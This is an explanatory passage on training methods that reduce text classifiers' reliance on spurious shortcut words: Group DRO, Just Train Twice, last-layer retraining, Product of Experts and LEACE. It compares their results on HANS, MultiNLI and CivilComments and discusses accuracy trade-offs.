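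Group DRO can fail when a neural network memorises its training examples. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, grouping examples by category and by whether the hypothesis contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". When BERT fitted nearly every training example, the loss was close to zero in all six groups, so Group DRO had nothing left to improve. Its worst-group accuracy was 66.4%, against 65.7% for ordinary training. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 77.7% for Group DRO and 66.0% for ordinary training, while average accuracy was 81.4% and 82.8% respectively.

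The simpler remedy of giving all groups equal weight reached only 64.8% worst-group accuracy. However, Sagawa and colleagues prove that for logistic regression, some fixed weighting of the data has the same solution as Group DRO. For logistic regression on word counts, Group DRO therefore finds good data weights automatically. It still needs a penalty on large coefficients, because a classifier with more words than documents can usually also fit its training data perfectly.

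### Training twice

Labelling the group of every training text is expensive. Just Train Twice, which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) introduced in a paper of the same name, uses a classifier's mistakes instead. A trial classifier trains briefly, and the training texts it gets wrong form an error set E. The final classifier then minimises

loss = λ × Σ (losses on texts in E) + Σ (losses on all other texts)

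where λ is greater than 1. If the trial classifier treats every email as an outage report, E contains the billing emails, and these count λ times in the final training.

On CivilComments, the group with the lowest accuracy made up 0.9% of the training data and 7.8% of the error set. On MultiNLI, the lowest-accuracy group's share rose only from 1.0% to 2.2%. Worst-group accuracy also improved more on CivilComments, from 57.4% to 69.3%, than on MultiNLI, from 67.9% to 72.6%. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points on CivilComments and 3.8 points on MultiNLI.

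The method still needs group labels on a validation set to choose λ and the length of the trial training. On a set of bird pictures, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% when Liu and colleagues used group labels to choose these settings, but 62.5% when they used average accuracy. Just Train Twice also can't help with the original footers. A classifier that relies on "ticket" identifies every billing message correctly, so its error set contains no message that contradicts the footer.

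### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may also have learned the relevant features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on pictures that showed every water bird against water and every land bird against land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on pictures with mixed backgrounds but 94% on the same kind of birds against a plain grey background. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

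Deep Feature Reweighting replaces the network's last layer and keeps the rest frozen. The new layer is a logistic regression trained on a small set of texts, with the same number from each group. With hand-labelled groups, this raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) calls last-layer retraining the state of the art for this problem. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) studied why it works even when the retraining data aren't fully balanced, and found that the benefit comes mainly from better group balance. When the retraining data were as unbalanced as the original training data, retraining the last layer did no better than ordinary training.

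### Training beside a shallow model

Product of Experts needs no group labels. It needs a deliberately weak model that captures the shortcut, and it trains the main model on the product of the two models' probabilities:

P(y | x) ∝ P_shallow(y | x) × P_main(y | x)

Only the main model classifies new texts. With two categories, multiplying the two models' probabilities amounts to adding their log-odds. If the shallow model already gives every email odds of 4 to 1 in favour of an outage, the main model can't lower the loss by learning the same thing from "regards". It has to learn what distinguishes the two kinds of email.

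The shallow model is often a bag-of-words model. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) paired BERT with a neural bag-of-words model. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) instead used a linear classifier with features such as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) trained the shallow and main models at the same time and gained 4.4 points on HANS, the inference test that exposes reliance on shared words.

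The shallow model has to capture the shortcut that the training is meant to discourage. With a closely related method, *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) improved HANS results most when the shallow model used word-overlap features. A shallow model given only the hypothesis helped less because it had no information about which words the two sentences shared.

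*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) shows that using a weak model can also work when nobody has identified the shortcut. The risk is that the weak model learns something useful, which the main model is then less likely to learn. The paper suggests that this may have happened on one question-answering dataset.

### Erasing a direction

*LEACE* (2023) removes a feature from the vectors that represent the texts. Its formula is

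r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − m)

where x is a text's vector and m is the average vector. W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, Π keeps only the part that correlates with the feature, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result gives texts with and without the feature the same average vector. No linear classifier can then predict the feature better than a constant guess could, and no other linear adjustment achieves this with a smaller average change. Fitting the formula requires knowing which texts have the feature.

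The method also works on word counts, where it subtracts from each word's count the part that the suspect word predicts. Suppose that "down" occurs once in each outage message in the combined collection and never in billing messages, so that it averages 0.8 per email and 0.2 per web message. Erasing "regards" lowers the count of "down" by 0.3 in every email and raises it by 0.3 in every web message. An outage email ends up with 0.7 and a billing web message with 0.3. "Down" still separates the categories, but the gap between these two messages has shrunk from 1 to 0.4, and a word that was weaker evidence of the category might no longer separate them.

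With the original footers, a message contains "ticket" four times exactly when it is about billing. Erasing that feature would therefore also erase everything a linear classifier could use to recognise billing, including "invoice".

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a variant called SPLINCE, which is meant to limit such losses by preserving the covariance between the vectors and the correct category. According to the same paper, nonlinear classifiers may still recover a feature after LEACE has erased it.

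### Which methods suit word counts

| Method | What someone has to supply | Use with logistic regression on word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | the group of every training text | works, and equals some reweighting of the data |
| Just Train Twice | the groups of a validation set | works if the mistakes reveal the shortcut |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | a small set with balanced groups | same as retraining on balanced data |
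| Product of Experts | a shallow model that captures the shortcut | works if the shallow model sees only the suspect words |
| LEACE | the suspect feature of every text | works, but also changes the counts of related words |

Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only a model's last layer, so for a linear classifier, which has no other layers, it is the same as retraining the whole model. Product of Experts needs a main model that can learn something the shallow one can't. If both are linear and use the same word counts, the shallow model learns everything the main model could, and the main model's weights stay at zero. A developer could instead fit the weights of the suspect words first, hold them fixed while fitting the other weights, and leave the suspect words out when classifying new messages.

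Naive Bayes computes its parameters directly from word counts and doesn't minimise a classification loss, so Group DRO and Product of Experts don't apply to it without changes. It can use the upweighting from Just Train Twice by counting each misclassified text several times.

### The comparison on BERT and RoBERTa

In the UNMASK experiments of August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava compared all of these methods except Group DRO. They formed the groups with the same code that had detected the suspect patterns, so nobody had to label the groups by hand. The table gives accuracy on HANS and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, averaged over three training runs.

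| Training | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.41% | 74.48% | 58.97% | 55.66% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | no gain | no gain | 71.84% | 72.12% |
| The same groups, whole model retrained | 56.84% | 76.73% | 67.03% | 71.78% |
| Product of Experts | 63.84% | 78.01% | 65.96% | 64.88% |
| Product of Experts with group weights | 64.99% | 78.56% | 64.66% | 61.81% |
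| Just Train Twice | 58.22% | 72.45% | not tested | not tested |
| LEACE | 57.34% | 71.57% | 65.41% | 64.55% |

On CivilComments, Deep Feature Reweighting did about as well with these automatic groups as it had with hand-labelled ones (70.1%), although the patterns covered only six of the eight identity groups. The choice of patterns mattered, since BERT reached only 64.80% when the ten words with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) defined the groups.

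The best result on HANS was a gain of 12.58 points for BERT, which started at 52.41%. Half of the pairs in HANS are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. After the gain, BERT still got many of the other pairs wrong. When the two sentences in these pairs merely shared their words, accuracy rose from 9.5% to 55.5%, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points between runs. When the hypothesis was an unbroken piece of the premise, as in "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced", accuracy rose only from 1.4% to 19.3%.

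LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples by about 15 points. Part of this drop may be due to how Ravuru and Srivastava applied LEACE. They describe the erasure as an orthogonal projection, but the projection in *LEACE* is generally not orthogonal, and an orthogonal one can change the vectors more than necessary.

Just Train Twice was left out of the CivilComments test because BERT made mistakes on only about 3% of examples, too few for the method to work. Liu and colleagues had avoided this problem by stopping the first round of training early.

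### Why the order reverses

Deep Feature Reweighting was the best remedy on CivilComments but brought no improvement on HANS. Product of Experts with group weights did best on HANS and worst among the remedies on CivilComments. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to differences between the shortcuts. In natural language inference, the shortcuts involve sentence structure and are spread over three categories, and a new last layer can't separate them. On CivilComments, mentions of identity groups all push the prediction towards one category, and BERT's frozen layers already separate toxic comments from harmless ones well.

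The point about sentence structure is convincing for HANS. To recognize that "the doctor paid the actor" doesn't imply "the actor paid the doctor", a model has to represent who paid whom. If BERT lost that information because fine-tuning on MultiNLI didn't require it, a new last layer can't recover it. Product of Experts trains the whole network, so it can change what the network represents.

But Kirichenko and colleagues gained almost 9 points on MultiNLI's worst group with a frozen network, so freezing isn't always a handicap in natural language inference. In the UNMASK experiments, BERT's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 62.07% to 37.93%. One likely reason for the difference is that Ravuru and Srivastava took their balanced groups from the training data, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues used held-out data and found that reusing training data works less well. The procedure was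 also unstable. With the original form of regularisation, BERT's ordinary accuracy on MultiNLI was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three runs.

The two tests also measure different things. MultiNLI's categories are equal in size, but only about 8% of the comments in the full CivilComments collection are toxic. Ordinary BERT did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, so its lowest score came from missing toxicity. Balancing the groups also balances the categories, which makes a classifier more likely to call any comment toxic. Raising the toxic share from 8% to 50% multiplies the odds of toxicity by 11.5, enough to move a comment from a 20% probability of toxicity to 74% without changing the weight of any word.

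Some of the 13-point gain for BERT probably comes from this shift. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels alone matches Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. The shift can't be the full explanation, because Product of Experts with group weights also takes the categories into account and reached only 64.66%. However, weights often have little effect on a large network that can fit all its training data, and a new last layer is much less able to fit all the data.

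Ravuru and Srivastava also repeated their editing test on BERT after applying each method. Removing the suspect patterns changed the model's probabilities 62% less than before with Deep Feature Reweighting and 52% less with Product of Experts. By that measure, Deep Feature Reweighting reduced the reliance more, although it did not improve performance on HANS. But the edits would have no effect on a classifier that gave every text the same probabilities, so a drop in reliance is useful only if the classifier can use better evidence instead.

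### What the gains cost

With Deep Feature Reweighting, BERT's average accuracy on CivilComments fell from 92.59% to 90.99%, or about 16 more errors per 1,000 comments. Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier reported a larger drop, from 92.1% to 87.2%. The drop was smaller with Product of Experts on natural language inference, where BERT's ordinary MultiNLI accuracy fell by about one point. According to *Learning from others' mistakes*, such drops probably occur because training concentrates on the examples the weak model gets wrong. Adding the main model's ordinary training loss back in is meant to limit them.

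Training a classifier to rely less on a misleading word unavoidably loses some accuracy, as deleting the word does, because the word can still be useful. For example, "Regards" helps to sort emails as long as 80% of the emails that contain it are about outages.

Changing how a toxicity classifier is trained can reduce false alarms on harmless comments about identity groups but make it miss more toxic ones. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT with Product of Experts, using either their own patterns or one of three simpler sets, such as the top words by PMI. They compared accuracy on harmless and toxic comments for each of the eight identity groups. With their patterns, BERT was more accurate on harmless comments about all eight groups, by up to 6.1 points, with the largest gains for comments that mention Black or LGBTQ people. It was less accurate on toxic comments about all eight, by up to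 5.9 points.

Worst-group accuracy doesn't show this trade-off. It was 65.96% with their patterns and 69.34% with the PMI words, but the average over all 16 groups differed by less than half a point. The PMI words have the higher worst-group accuracy because the lowest score happens to be on toxic comments. Which version is better depends on whether it is worse to remove harmless comments about a minority or to leave up abusive ones, and reporting both error rates makes that choice easier.

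### Words the model does not exploit

Changing the training can reduce a classifier's reliance on a word or pattern only if that reliance exists. If a word has a weight of zero in a linear classifier, deleting it changes no prediction. If a network does equally well on texts with and without some pattern, there is no performance gap for balancing the groups to close, and discarding texts to make the groups equal in size reduces the training data.

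Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on IMDB film reviews, using the eight patterns of sentiment words that had failed the editing test. BERT's accuracy was 92.07% with ordinary training, 91.85% with Deep Feature Reweighting and 92.04% with Product of Experts. Deep Feature Reweighting raised accuracy by about one point on SST-2 but lowered it by 0.8 points on Yelp and 3.7 points on a set of tweets. These figures come from a single training run, so the small differences mean little.

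LEACE, by contrast, lowered accuracy on IMDB to 72.22%. A review containing "excellent" tends to contain other praise, and LEACE removes whatever correlates with the pattern, so here it removes most of the opinion. The drop in accuracy also suggests that BERT did use the information these words carry, although the edits had barely changed its predictions. A word that passes a correlation test but fails an editing test therefore isn't necessarily safe to erase, and the sentiment words weren't spurious.

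The evidence is weaker when only one pattern is in doubt. BERT did not clearly rely on interjections, and leaving them out of the CivilComments groups raised the worst-group accuracy of Deep Feature Reweighting from 70.67% to 71.84%, but the results varied by two to three points between runs.
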